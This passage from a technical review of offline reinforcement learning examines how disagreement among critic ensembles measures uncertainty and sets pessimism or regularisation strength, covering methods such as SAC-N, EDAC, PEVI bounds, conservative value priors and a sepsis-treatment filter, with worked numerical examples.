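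Only 6 of the 720 possible orderings give a coefficient of 0.943 or more, so the trend is unlikely to be due to chance. But if error grows as actions become more random, any quantity that also grows with randomness will correlate with error, including the mixing proportion. The result also doesn't establish that disagreement can identify the riskier of two individual actions, because averaging removes the variation between individual cases. If disagreement and error each equalled the mixing proportion plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, their correlation across individual cases would be only about 0.10. But averaging 1,024 cases per level would almost always put the six levels in the same order on both measures, giving a rank correlation of 1.

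Unsupported mass is the probability that the critics assign to a return above the 95th percentile of returns in the dataset. Despite its name, it does not measure whether the data contain an action. It would be high for a supported action with an excellent predicted outcome, but not for an unsupported action with a mediocre one. Li and colleagues caution that it does not prove that an action is out of distribution.

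They also tested disagreement as a control signal. The critics' targets gave less weight to high sampled returns, and the strength of this reduction was either fixed at 0.1, 0.3 or 0.6, or rose in proportion to disagreement up to 0.6. The table shows how much the critics overestimated returns, as a share of the range of returns in the data, and how often the policy succeeded.

| Strength of pessimism | Overestimation | Success rate |
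|---|---|---|
| None | 0.380 | 49.0% |
| Fixed at 0.1 | 0.300 | 50.5% |
| Fixed at 0.3 | 0.220 | 45.5% |
| Fixed at 0.6 | 0.105 | 36.5% |
| Set by disagreement | 0.165 | 51.5% |

The adaptive rule's success rate was only one point higher than the best constant's, and the standard deviation across the eight seeds was about nine points. The difference is larger at the same level of overestimation. Interpolating between the fixed strengths suggests that a constant that reduced overestimation to 0.165, as the adaptive rule did, would succeed about 41% of the time, roughly ten points less than the adaptive rule. This suggests that using disagreement concentrated pessimism on actions where it did less harm. The rule could also have gained from changing its strength during training, and the experiment did not separate this effect from that of choosing the right actions.

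### A filter for sepsis treatments

*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) uses disagreement more modestly, to filter proposed treatments. Every four hours, its system recommends one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. A language model trained to imitate clinicians proposes eight candidates. The system discards those with high disagreement, unless that would discard them all, and then selects the remaining candidate that a critic values most highly.

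Pei and colleagues use a critic made of three networks, each with two output heads on shared layers. They average the first heads' outputs across the networks, do the same for the second heads, and take the absolute difference between the two averages. They describe this difference as a ranking signal, and state that it is neither the ensemble's variance nor a calibrated measure of epistemic uncertainty.

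The construction explains why. Both heads of a network train on the same targets, and only for treatments that clinicians actually gave. For any other treatment, the values are extrapolations from the same shared layers. Averaging the networks before taking the difference then removes most of what an ensemble usually measures. Write the prediction of head j in network m as

Q_mj = c_m + h_mj,

where c_m is the part common to both heads. The c terms cancel in the gap, however much the three networks disagree. If c varies across networks with a standard deviation of 1, and the h terms vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average gap is only about 0.13.

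The filter's cutoff is the 75th percentile of the gap on clinicians' own decisions in a validation set, so the gap does not need meaningful units. Multiplying every gap by ten would not change which actions pass the filter. Using the 75th percentile also means that a quarter of the treatments clinicians gave in that set exceed the cutoff, so the gap is a rough guide to what the data contain.

Evidence that the filter improves the policy is mixed. When Pei and colleagues added the filter, one estimate of policy value, from a separately fitted value model, rose slightly from 0.678 to 0.685. When they replaced the language model with a small numerical network that also imitates clinicians, the filter lowered the same estimate from 0.769 to 0.711. A second estimator, which reweights patients by how closely their treatment matched the policy, gave a narrower confidence interval with the filter,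 but the effective sample size for the filtered policy was only 1.9 patients out of 500. These data cannot establish whether the filter removed bad treatments, and Pei and colleagues regard it as a conservative option rather than a source of value.

### When the critics agree and are wrong

When value estimates for an unsupported action agree, they are sometimes correct, because networks can generalise. An and colleagues wanted their method to permit such actions. On the medium datasets, SAC-N and EDAC chose a wider range of actions than CQL, a standard algorithm that lowers the values of unrecorded actions, and scored higher. On Hopper-medium, for example, SAC-N scored 100.3 and CQL 61.9. Disagreement is therefore more useful for measuring possible error than for testing whether the data contain an action.

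The trouble comes when the critics share an error. Suppose critic i's error at some action is b + eᵢ, where b is common to all critics and the eᵢ are independent with standard deviation σ. The expected squared error of the mean of N critics is

b² + σ²/N,

but the spread estimates only σ. If b is 2 and σ is 1, the typical error is about 2.02 with ten critics and 2.00 with 100, and the spread is about 1 in both cases. Adding critics yields a more precise measurement of the wrong quantity.

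Critics can share errors for several reasons. If an action has only one record, with a reward that was unusually high by chance, every critic that trains on that record learns the same inflated value. If the critics share a target, an error in the next state's estimated value affects the training of all of them. Networks with the same architecture also tend to extrapolate similarly, as the aligned gradients on Hopper-medium illustrate.

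Subtracting a multiple of the spread removes such errors only if the spread is larger where they occur. In the earlier example of ten worthless actions, the actor chose an action whose estimate was too high by 1.54 on average. If all critics share those errors and their spread is 0.5 at every action, a lower confidence bound reduces all ten scores equally, so the actor still chooses the same action. A multiple above about 3.1 would bring that action's score below its true value on average, but only by lowering the other nine scores just as much.

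Errors of this kind are more likely with expert data. If an expert takes one action in each state, a critic can fit every target from the state alone, and it cannot learn from the data how value depends on the action. All members of the ensemble may then predict similar high values for any action. This would explain why ten critics did not keep the policy to the expert's actions on Hopper.

An and colleagues' results show that the problem can be overcome. On their expert dataset for Hopper, SAC-N scored 110.3 with several hundred critics, compared with 0.7 for SAC with two critics and 107.7 for behavioural cloning. The minimum of 500 Gaussian estimates is about 3.0 standard deviations below the mean, twice as far as the minimum of ten, so the larger penalty may account for part of the success. But SAC-N scored only 9.5 on a task in which a simulated robot hand turns a pen, compared with 25.8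 for behavioural cloning and 52.1 for EDAC. The dataset for that task contains only 25 human demonstrations and 5,000 time steps.

### Reward scale and unfinished training

Disagreement also changes for reasons unrelated to the data's coverage, such as the scale of the rewards, to which it is proportional. Li and colleagues correct for this by dividing disagreement by the difference between the 95th and 5th percentiles of returns in the dataset. In a task that never ends, adding a constant to every reward leaves this divisor unchanged, unlike the mean absolute value that TD3+BC uses. But a single divisor does not correct for differences between states within a task. If the critics' errors grow with the size of the values they predict, states with high values will show more disagreement than equally well-covered states with low values.

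Disagreement also depends on the stage of training, because information about distant rewards takes many updates to reach a state. Suppose every step gives a reward of 1 and each round of training extends a critic's estimate by one step. After n rounds at γ = 0.99, the estimate is 100(1 − 0.99ⁿ). If one critic has completed 100 rounds and another 110, their estimates are 63.4 and 66.9, so they differ by 3.5 even with perfect data. After 500 and 510 rounds, the difference is only 0.06. A rule that adapts the constraint to disagreement would therefore tighten it early in training and relax it later, whatever the data contained.

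A shared target removes this source of disagreement, although members can still differ in how quickly they fit it. An and colleagues found that random actions had the higher spread throughout training, so comparing actions at any one time can be informative even while the overall level of disagreement drifts. Li and colleagues calculated their correlations only at the end of training, though their adaptive rule used disagreement from the start.

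### Ranking and calibration

Disagreement ranks well if larger disagreement goes with larger error. It is calibrated if its size matches the size of the error, so about 68% of Gaussian errors, for example, fall within one standard deviation. Ranking is enough for a rule that compares candidates with a cutoff, as the sepsis filter does. A strength α that varies continuously with disagreement needs more than ranking but less than full calibration.

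A rule that sets α to a multiple of disagreement requires disagreement to be roughly proportional to error, which a rank correlation cannot establish. Suppose value estimates in three states are typically wrong by 1, 2 and 10. If disagreement in those states is 0.1, 0.2 and 1, it is badly calibrated, but a multiplier ten times larger corrects this. If disagreement is 1, 2 and 3, it ranks the states perfectly and equals the error in the first two, yet any multiplier that suits those two gives the last state less than a third of the regularisation strength it needs.

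The requirement is weaker if the same α is used for a whole batch of states, because only the average disagreement then has to track the average error. Li and colleagues' comparison of averages is more relevant to this use than to setting α for each state separately.

Calibration matters when the same rule must work on a new dataset. If disagreement underestimates error tenfold on one dataset and threefold on another, each needs its own multiplier, and choosing it by running the trained policies brings back the problem that made a fixed α unattractive. Comparing disagreement with actual errors on held-out records may not give the right multiplier either, because those records contain only supported actions, and the ratio of error to disagreement may be quite different for unsupported ones. Li and colleagues could measure errors at random actions because they had a simulator to try them in,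 which an offline agent lacks.

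## Why should uncertainty make a policy cautious?

A penalty for uncertainty can stop an actor from choosing overestimated actions only if some value estimates are more uncertain than others, because an equal penalty on every action doesn't change which one scores highest. Uncertainty usually does differ between actions, since most datasets record some actions far more often than others.

Suppose a state has one good action, with a true value of 0.5, and 20 worthless actions, each with a true value of 0. The dataset records the good action 100 times and each worthless action once. If each recorded reward has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the value estimate is 0.1 for the good action and 1 for each worthless one. The highest of the 20 worthless estimates averages 1.87, so an actor that takes the action with the highest estimate chooses the good one in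 only about one dataset in a thousand.

A lower confidence bound subtracts k standard errors from each estimate. With k = 2, the good action's score averages 0.3, and a worthless action must be overestimated by about 2.3 standard deviations to exceed that. The good action scores highest in about 80% of datasets with k = 2 and about 99% with k = 3.

*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) uses a similar example and calls the effect spurious correlation. The policy and the estimation errors depend on the same dataset, so the policy favours actions whose errors happen to be positive. The errors would average to zero for a policy chosen independently of the data.

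A short proof shows how much a lower confidence bound helps. Let Q̂(a) be the estimate for action a, and suppose that a width Γ(a) is at least as large as the estimate's error for every action. Let a* be the best action and â the action with the highest lower bound. Then

Q(â) ≥ Q̂(â) − Γ(â) ≥ Q̂(a*) − Γ(a*) ≥ Q(a*) − 2Γ(a*).

The outer inequalities hold because the widths cover the errors, and the middle one holds because â has the highest lower bound. The loss is therefore at most 2Γ(a*), which doesn't depend on the widths of the other actions. However, the argument requires every action's width to cover its error in the same dataset. In the example, widths of two standard errors cover all 21 errors in only about 38% of datasets, while widths of three cover them in about 94%.

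### The pessimistic value iteration bound

Jin and colleagues extended this argument to sequences of decisions. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration (PEVI), treats episodes of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1 and no discounting. It works backwards from the last step. At step h, it uses the data to estimate the expected reward plus the value V̂ of the next state. Call this estimate T̂ₕ(s, a), and call the quantity it estimates Tₕ(s, a). The algorithm then sets

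Q̂ₕ(s, a) = T̂ₕ(s, a) − Γₕ(s, a),

clips the result to the range of possible returns, and takes the action with the highest Q̂ₕ. That action's score becomes the state's value for the step before.

The width Γ is valid at confidence 1 − ξ if, with at least that probability, |T̂ₕ(s, a) − Tₕ(s, a)| ≤ Γₕ(s, a) for every state, action and step at once. (*On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states the same condition for discounted problems.) When the widths hold, the learned policy π̂ satisfies

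V*(s₁) − V^π̂(s₁) ≤ 2 Σₕ E_π*[Γₕ(sₕ, aₕ)],

where V* is the value of the best policy π*, and the expectation runs over the states and actions that π* would meet in the real environment. In words, the loss is at most twice the total uncertainty along the best policy's own path.

To see why, let eₕ = Tₕ − Q̂ₕ be the amount by which PEVI undervalues a state and action, given its values for the next step. Jin and colleagues prove that a policy that is greedy with respect to Q̂ loses at most

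Σₕ E_π*[eₕ] − Σₕ E_π̂[eₕ].

If Γ is valid, eₕ lies between 0 and 2Γₕ. The sum of eₕ along the learned policy's path then cannot increase the loss, so the loss is at most the sum of eₕ along the best policy's path.

Earlier theory typically assumed that the data covered all states and actions to some minimum degree. PEVI needs good coverage only of the states and actions that π* visits. A log of one good route through a city would be enough, even if it contained nothing about the other streets, because the large uncertainty widths for those streets would keep the policy off them.

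The same caution makes a pessimistic policy avoid regions where the data are uninformative, even if their true value is high (*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). If the best policy visits such a region, Γ is large there and the bound is weak. For environments whose rewards and transitions are linear in known features, Jin and colleagues prove that PEVI's worst-case guarantee matches the best any algorithm can achieve, up to factors of H and the number of features d.

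In that linear setting, the valid width is

Γ(s, a) = c √(φᵀ(ΦᵀΦ + I)⁻¹φ),

which is the standard error derived earlier for the linear case, with a small correction, I, and a multiplier c in place of σ.

The multiplier c is large, though. It equals an unspecified constant times dH√log(2dHK/ξ), where K is the number of episodes. With ten features, 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps, ξ = 0.05 and a constant of 1, c is about 44,500. No policy can fall short of the best one by more than 1,000 here, so the bound is informative only if Γ averages less than 0.5 along the best path. With one feature per state-action pair, that would require about eight billion records of each pair, but the whole dataset has only one million records. The theorem explains why a penalty should increase with uncertainty, but it doesn't give a usable size for that penalty.

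### What an invalid width does

If Γ is too small somewhere, PEVI can overvalue actions there, and maximisation will tend to find them. Let δₕ(s, a) be the amount by which the error exceeds Γ, or zero if Γ covers it. Then eₕ can fall to −δₕ or rise to 2Γₕ + δₕ, and the bound becomes

Σₕ E_π*[2Γₕ + δₕ] + Σₕ E_π̂[δₕ].

The last sum follows the learned policy's path, so it is no longer enough for the data to cover the best path. A single region with a badly understated width can ruin the result if the policy goes there, and the region's inflated value makes that more likely.

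This helps to explain why expert data can be ideal in theory but difficult in practice. The data cover the best path closely, so Γ is small along it. But Γ must also be large at all the actions the expert never took, and deep critics may wrongly agree on the values of those actions.

To be valid, Γ must be large enough to cover the error, so ranking actions correctly is not enough. An overly large Γ is still valid, but it weakens the bound and may keep the policy from making real improvements.

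### Taking the minimum of N critics

For deep networks, nobody knows how to compute a valid Γ, so ensemble methods use the spread of the critics in its place. (Some methods that learn a model of the environment penalise the model's estimated error instead.)

SAC-N, from An and colleagues, extends soft actor-critic (SAC), an online algorithm that trains a policy to assign probabilities to actions, with a bonus for varied actions. While SAC trains two critics and uses the lower value estimate, SAC-N trains N critics and uses the lowest, both in the critics' shared target and in the actor's objective.

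The minimum of the N estimates acts as a rough lower confidence bound, equivalent to subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean. The table shows how that multiple grows with N when the estimates are independent and normally distributed.

| Number of critics | Expected minimum, in standard deviations below the mean |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 50 | 2.25 |
| 500 | 3.04 |

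Taking the minimum of N critics lowers the value estimate by a multiple of their standard deviation, and that multiple rises very slowly with N. By an approximate formula that An and colleagues use, it would take about 19,000 critics to reach a penalty of four standard deviations, which MSG sets directly in one of its configurations. Taking the minimum avoids a separate penalty coefficient, but N then determines both how cautious the policy is and how much computation it needs.

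Subtracting a penalty based on the critics' spread from the target at every step resembles pessimistic value iteration (PEVI), because the penalties accumulate along the trajectory. PEVI's guarantee does not carry over, however, because the spread may be smaller than the critics' error.

Adding critics raised the average score over the 18 locomotion datasets from 16.2 for SAC, with its usual two critics, to 84.5 for SAC-N. The benefit varied with coverage roughly as the theory suggests. On HalfCheetah-expert, which is narrow, SAC scored −0.8 and SAC-N scored 105.2. The extra critics did not help on HalfCheetah-full-replay, which holds everything an agent experienced on its way to expert performance. SAC scored 86.8 there and SAC-N scored 84.5.

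The number of critics SAC-N needed to work well varied just as widely, from five or fewer on the medium-replay and full-replay datasets to hundreds on some Hopper datasets.

### Making the critics' gradients differ

Let gᵢ be the gradient of critic i's estimate with respect to the action, scaled to length 1. To push these gradients apart at each recorded action, EDAC adds

η/(N − 1) × Σ gᵢᵀgⱼ, summed over all pairs i ≠ j,

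to the critics' loss. Each product is the cosine of the angle between two gradients, and the coefficient η controls how strongly the term acts.

Ideally, An and colleagues would increase the variance in the direction where the critics disagree least. This requires the smallest eigenvalue of the gradients' covariance matrix, which takes a lot of computation to find during training. They instead maximise the sum of the eigenvalues, which equals 1 − ‖ḡ‖², where ḡ is the average of the scaled gradients.

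Critics can agree on the effect of a step in some direction even when the sum of the eigenvalues is large. In the earlier example, two critics had gradients 10° either side of a direction m. If training turns them to 60° either side, the sum rises from 0.03 to 0.75, yet a step along m still changes both predictions equally. The predicted improvement from a step of length 0.5 along m falls from 0.49 to 0.25, so in this case EDAC restrains the actor by reducing the predicted improvement without increasing the critics' disagreement about the step.

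Adding critics can close such gaps. For small steps, N critics can disagree in at most N − 1 independent directions, so covering all 24 degrees of freedom of the simulated robot hand would require at least 25 critics. However, pushing the gradients apart too strongly makes the critics as a group less useful for telling which action is better, because the sum reaches its maximum of 1 only when the average scaled gradient is zero.

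EDAC, with its smaller ensemble, took 30.8 seconds per 1,000 updates on Hopper-medium, compared with 44.1 for SAC-N. In *Q-Ensemble for Offline RL*, Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2022) reimplemented both algorithms and measured how long each took to come within two points of its published score. EDAC's updates were faster, but it needed more of them, so its total time was similar to that of SAC-N, which took up to nine hours on some datasets. TD3+BC never took more than two hours but scored much lower.

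Nikulin and colleagues also found a more efficient way to increase the penalty. They raised the training batch from 256 records to 10,000, multiplied the learning rate by the square root of that ratio, and needed at most 50 critics and no gradient term. Their version averaged 93.4 on nine locomotion datasets, the same as EDAC and slightly above SAC-N's 92.6.

The spread of value estimates is harder to use as a measure of evidence because it also depends on how long training runs. The spread at recorded actions levelled off during training, but the spread at random actions kept growing for much longer. Larger batches made it grow sooner, and SAC-N reached a similar ratio between the two spreads after ten million updates instead of one million. The same data can therefore produce a small or a large penalty.

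### Enlarging the penalty in the target

Soffair and Katz (2026), in *Reducing Overestimation by Measuring Critic Disagreement in Multi-Critics Architectures*, presented a penalty at the AAMAS conference that needs no additional critics. It changes the shared target to

y = r + γ [min Qᵢ(s′, a′) − κσ],

where σ is the standard deviation of the critics' estimates and κ is a fixed coefficient. They describe the penalty as adaptive, and contrast it with the fixed pessimism of taking the minimum.

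With TD3's two critics, the contrast disappears. The minimum of two numbers is their mean minus half the gap between them, so it already adapts to disagreement. If σ is also half the gap, as in the usual population formula, the bracket equals

mean − (1 + κ)/2 × gap.

The new term therefore enlarges a penalty that TD3 already has. At κ = 1, it doubles the average penalty from 0.56 to 1.13 standard deviations, which is about the penalty from taking the minimum of five critics. Unlike adding critics, it doesn't make the measured spread less noisy.

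Soffair and Katz added the term to TD3+BC and tested it on 12 D4RL datasets with five random seeds each. The largest average improvements were 11.8% on random data (κ = 1), 4.3% on medium data (κ = 0.1) and 6.5% on expert data (κ = 0.5). The best κ was smaller for medium data than for expert data, which does not fit their conclusion that κ should be larger for noisier data.

The percentages also give heavy weight to small and noisy changes. On the random dataset for Walker2d, the score rose from 9.6 to 11.7, a 22% gain that accounts for almost half of the average gain on random data, but the standard deviations across seeds were 7.6 and 9.8 points. The averages also use the best-performing scores, which one can identify only by running policies in the environment. The results are consistent with a modest benefit from more pessimism, but do not establish a rule for choosing κ.

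Training with the penalty also lowered disagreement among critics on most tasks. Soffair and Katz interpret this as reduced uncertainty, but the dataset had not changed, so the values of unsupported actions were no better known. More likely, the policy moved towards actions on which the critics agreed, or the estimates became smaller. Any rule that also sets α from disagreement would then relax the constraint because the penalty had lowered disagreement.

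### The case for maximising expected value

A Bayesian decision-maker instead starts with a prior distribution over possible environments, updates it on the data, and chooses the policy with the highest expected return under the posterior. This criterion does not penalise uncertainty about an action in itself.

Suppose one action is known to be worth 5, and another has a posterior mean of 7 with a standard deviation of 3. The second action's lower confidence bound with k = 1 is 4, so a policy that maximises this bound chooses the first. If the posterior is right, that choice gives up 2 units on average. *Conservative Value Priors* (Valdettaro, Li and Faisal, 2026) makes this objection to worst-case methods, citing earlier results that robustness to the worst case can significantly reduce average performance. It adds that ensemble methods may have to set the size of their penalty ad hoc.

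Maximisation need not select overestimates in this framework, because the prior pulls poorly supported estimates towards its own mean. Take the 21 actions again, and give each value a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. The posterior mean multiplies an average of n recorded rewards by

0.25 / (0.25 + 1/n),

which is 0.2 for one record and 0.96 for 100. The highest of the worthless actions' estimates then averages 0.37, while the good action's averages 0.48. Choosing the highest posterior mean finds the good action in about 78% of datasets, nearly as often as a lower confidence bound with k = 2, and without any term for uncertainty in the score.

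PEVI's guarantee holds in every environment where its widths are valid, whereas the Bayesian policy does best on average over environments drawn from the prior. The choice between them depends largely on how much one trusts the prior. With a very wide prior, both multipliers approach 1 and the overestimates reappear.

### Conservative value priors

Valdettaro and colleagues put the caution into the prior itself. Each value Q(s, a) starts with an independent normal distribution whose mean is low, so that actions look poor until the data suggest otherwise. Values are not observed directly, but each record constrains them through

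r = Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, π(s′)) + small noise.

The policy then maximises the posterior mean.

The theory distinguishes values that the data determine from those they don't. Following the policy from a recorded action produces a chain of records. If the chain reaches a terminal state or enters a loop, there are as many equations as unknown values, and the data determine them all. If it reaches an action with no record, the data don't determine that action's value or the values of the actions leading to it, even though those earlier actions were recorded.

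For any dataset and policy, a prior with a low enough mean and a large enough variance gives every undetermined value a lower posterior mean than every determined one (Theorem 1). A corollary is that a large enough variance brings the determined estimates arbitrarily close to the true values. A policy that maximises the posterior mean will then choose an action with a determined value wherever one exists.

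The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, a deterministic policy, and deterministic transitions and rewards. One record of an action is then as informative as a thousand, so the theorem covers missing data but not random outcomes. If rewards were random, following it could backfire. In the example with 21 actions, a very large prior variance would make the value estimate for an action with a single lucky reward almost equal to that reward, however low the prior mean. Valdettaro and colleagues acknowledge that a full Bayesian treatment of random environments would require a model of the environment.

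If the prior's mean is what someone actually expects from untried actions, the method maximises expected value. If the mean is set low only to keep the policy within the data, the method is another form of pessimism. One of their two recipes subtracts the smallest recorded reward from every reward and sets the prior mean to zero, which treats untried actions as no better than receiving the worst recorded reward forever. They warn that this can be too pessimistic. The other recipe uses a natural baseline, such as the value of doing nothing.

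One experiment computed the posterior exactly from four expert trajectories in mountain car, a small task in which an underpowered car must build up speed to climb a hill. The policy reached the goal from all 15 starting states tested, while ordinary TD3 failed on the same data. The posterior assigned low values to states outside the data even where the policy succeeded, so its estimates predicted performance there poorly.

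For larger problems, they add one term to the critic's loss,

w × average of (Q(s, π(s)) − μ)²,

where μ is the prior mean and w plays the role of an inverse prior variance. Added to SAC, this averaged 76.9 on 15 locomotion datasets, compared with 67.3 for CQL and 67.6 for TD3+BC. They left ensembles out of the comparison on grounds of cost, but An and colleagues' scores for SAC-N on the same 15 datasets average 82.5. Valdettaro and colleagues tuned w for each task and reported the best settings after running policies in the true environment, so the prior did not remove the need to choose a strength.

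On HalfCheetah-medium, reducing w improved the score until a critical point, below which training became unstable. Raising w too far lowered the score more gradually. If this pattern holds elsewhere, someone who can't test the policy should err on the side of too much regularisation.

### Policies that adapt after deployment

Once deployed, an offline agent can observe the effects of its actions. Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022) prove in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* that the policy that maximises the Bayesian objective, expected return under the posterior, must in general use these observations. They also prove that the best policy based only on the current state can have a much lower expected return.

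In one of their examples, an agent must leave a room with four doors, only one of which is unlocked. An image shows which one, but the agent has too little training data to read every image correctly. Suppose it assigns the doors probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. A deterministic policy that depends only on the current state keeps trying the most likely door and escapes in 40% of episodes. Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty does not help, because the policy would still repeat one choice. An adaptive policy tries another door after the first fails.

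APE-V treats each critic in an ensemble as a hypothesis about the environment. It starts with equal weights, and after each step it multiplies critic k's weight by exp(−Δₖ²), where Δₖ is the difference between that critic's estimate and the observed reward plus its discounted estimate for the next state. If two critics have errors of 0.5 and 2 on the first step, their weights become about 98% and 2%. The policy takes these weights as an input and maximises the weighted average of the critics. The errors scale with the rewards, so multiplying all rewards by ten would make the weights shift far more abruptly.

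In the door task with photographs as the identifying images, the adaptive policy often succeeded when only one critic valued the doors correctly. A policy trained on lower confidence bounds did badly in these cases because a single mistaken critic could lower the right door's score too far.

Results elsewhere were weaker. After training on 1,000 mazes, APE-V solved 79% of new ones, while a policy that used a lower confidence bound and one with no ensemble each solved 75%. The standard deviations across four seeds were three or four points, so this difference could be noise. The gap was clearer with 200 training mazes, where APE-V solved 31% and the other two solved 23% and 24%. On five D4RL locomotion datasets, APE-V beat SAC-N by 0.7 to 4.2 points on four and lost by 3.3 on the fifth. Ghosh and colleagues call the improvement on D4RL relatively minor, and suggest that these datasets seldom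 leave several distinct hypotheses to choose between.

To adapt, an agent also has to survive its mistakes. An agent that tries a locked door can try another, but a robot that falls may be unable to use what it learned. A fall lowers the expected return in the Bayesian objective, so an adaptive policy may avoid the same risky action that a lower confidence bound would reject. Both methods need at least one critic to predict the fall in order to account for it.

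## How does disagreement become a regularisation strength?

The regularisation strength α controls how far the value estimates as a whole can pull the policy away from the behaviour policy, whereas a lower confidence bound lowers the estimate for each uncertain action. To set α from disagreement, a designer must choose which actions to measure disagreement on, how to make that measure comparable across tasks, which function maps it to α, and whether α applies to a dataset, a state or a single action.

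### Which actions to score

Disagreement among critics is defined for a single action in a single state, but α usually applies to a whole state or batch, so the designer has to choose the actions at which to compare the critics. Disagreement at the recorded action measures how well the data determine that action's value, but the policy may choose a quite different action. The policy's action is more relevant because its value drives the policy update, but a score based on it changes whenever the policy changes. The largest disagreement over all actions avoids this dependence, but it may come from an action that no sensible policy would take.

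The designer must also decide whether to compare values or differences in value. Adding 10 to all of one critic's estimates leaves the policy it recommends unchanged but raises the gap between the critics at every action. Unfinished training produces such offsets. In the earlier example, critics trained for 100 and 110 rounds valued the same state at 63.4 and 66.9. If they value the recorded action at 63.0 and 66.4, they estimate improvements of 0.4 and 0.5, a difference of only 0.1. A rule based on the plain gap of 3.5 would tighten the constraint even though the critics nearly agree on the improvement. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (Oren, Vadocz and colleagues, 2026) bases regularisation strength on uncertainty about an action's advantage, which is its value minus the average value under the current policy. However, its formula treats the errors at different actions as independent,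 so an offset shared by all of a critic's estimates still increases the calculated uncertainty.

### Making the score comparable across tasks

In the KL-regularised policy, α has the same units as value, so a rule that sets α to disagreement divided by a pure number adjusts to the reward scale automatically, but this property is easy to lose.

TD3+BC divides Q by its mean absolute value, so disagreement must be divided by the same number. Otherwise, multiplying the rewards by ten would make the constraint ten times as tight. The effect of a fixed cap on α also depends on the reward scale, because larger rewards make α reach the cap more often. In TD3+BC, α multiplies a squared distance between actions, so the right conversion from disagreement to α depends on the units of the actions too.

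Even with the right units, the same disagreement can mean different things in different tasks, so *UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) divides it by a quantile of the Bellman errors on held-out records. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) uses disagreement for another purpose, adding a term to the critics' loss that pulls two critics together. It also normalises their disagreement, because the size of Q-values varies so much between tasks.

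### From score to strength

The simplest function makes α proportional to disagreement, which keeps the critics' noise small relative to α. This makes sense if the policy should be insensitive to noise, but maximising expected return can lead to a different function.

Suppose an action is one-dimensional and x is its distance from the recorded action. Moving by x changes the true value by gx − cx². The critic knows the curvature c but estimates the slope as g + e, where the error e has mean zero and standard deviation σ. With the penalty αx², the actor chooses

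x = (g + e) / (2(c + α)).

The expected change in true value is therefore

g² / (2(c + α)) − c(g² + σ²) / (4(c + α)²),

which is highest at

α = cσ²/g².

The best strength in this problem grows with the square of the noise. If c and g are both 1, the best α is 0.25 for σ = 0.5, 1 for σ = 1 and 4 for σ = 2. Since nobody knows g in advance, a practical rule has to use a typical slope instead. It also depends on the errors averaging to zero, which they don't when all critics overestimate the same actions.

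Other designs use more flexible functions. UNIQ uses a sigmoid to keep its setting between two limits. CURE, the method in *Bootstrap Ensemble Uncertainty for State-Adaptive Regularization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trains a network to output the coefficients. An upper limit prevents one noisy estimate from stopping learning, but it treats all disagreements beyond the limit alike. A lower limit matters when two critics agree by chance or because neither has learned anything yet.

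### One strength per dataset, state or action

A single α for the whole dataset averages out much of the noise in disagreement, but also averages over real differences in coverage. Suppose a dataset contains two equally common states, the critics disagree by 0.1 in the first and 4 in the second, and α equals disagreement. A shared α would be the mean, 2.05, which is about twenty times too high for the first state and about half the value the second would get if α were set separately for each state.

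Setting α for each state fixes this, but a state can itself contain both well-known and poorly known actions. Oren and colleagues therefore derive a strength for each action. They give each true advantage a normal prior with mean zero and standard deviation τ. If the estimate Â has error variance σ_A², its posterior mean is Â multiplied by

τ² / (τ² + σ_A²).

Using this reduced advantage in the KL formula is equivalent to dividing Â by

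α(s, a) = α₀ (1 + σ_A²(s, a)/τ²),

where α₀ is the strength for an action with no uncertainty. The reduction has the same form as in the one-dimensional example, with τ in place of the unknown slope. In their derivation, the reference is the current policy, which an offline algorithm can replace with the behaviour policy.

Oren and colleagues compared setting regularisation strength per action with setting it per state in Gumbel AlphaZero, a program that learns board games through self-play and tree search. The original program sets one strength for each position and loosens it as the most-visited move gets more visits, so a single well-searched move also loosens the constraint on poorly searched ones. Basing the strength on each move's own visit count improved the program's play on a 9×9 Go board by about 108 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 65% of games against the original. The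 result supports finer control of the strength, but because self-play keeps producing new games, it doesn't establish that critic disagreement is accurate enough to provide that control offline.

### A bound on how far two policies can differ

The clearest theoretical link between disagreement and α comes from *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hussing, d'Aliberti et al., 2026), which addresses a different problem. Training the same algorithm twice with different random seeds may produce policies that behave quite differently, even if they earn similar rewards. The paper studies how to make their behaviour more consistent.

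Their Theorem 4.1 concerns Boltzmann policies, which give each action a probability proportional to exp(Q/α). This is the KL-regularised policy with a uniform reference. Fix a state with finitely many actions, and let D be the largest absolute difference between two critics over those actions. For any κ above zero, if both policies use the same α and

α ≥ D/κ,

then the KL divergence between them is at most 2κ.

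The proof begins with the ratio of the two probabilities for an action a:

log(π₁(a)/π₂(a)) = (Q₁(a) − Q₂(a))/α + log(Z₂/Z₁),

where Zᵢ = Σ exp(Qᵢ(b)/α) makes the probabilities of policy i sum to 1. Averaging the left side over π₁ gives the KL divergence. The average of (Q₁ − Q₂)/α is at most D/α, and therefore at most κ.

The remaining step is to bound the ratio Z₂/Z₁. For every action b, Q₂(b) is at most Q₁(b) + D, so

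exp(Q₂(b)/α) ≤ e^κ exp(Q₁(b)/α).

Summing over b gives Z₂ ≤ e^κ Z₁, so log(Z₂/Z₁) is at most κ. Adding the two parts gives 2κ.

Hussing and colleagues mention the KL formula for a general reference policy, but state and prove the theorem only for a uniform one. Offline reinforcement learning needs the theorem extended to the case where both policies use the behaviour policy β as their reference, so that β(a) multiplies each exponential.

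The factor β(a) cancels in the ratio π₁(a)/π₂(a). Each term in Z₂ is still at most e^κ times the matching term in Z₁, because both contain the same β(b). The rest of the proof is unchanged, so the bound of 2κ holds. Actions with β(a) = 0 have zero probability under both policies, so D only needs to cover actions that the behaviour policy can take.

The extension requires both policies to use the same β. If each run fits its own behaviour model, and the two models' log-probabilities differ by at most δ, the same argument gives a bound of 2(κ + δ).

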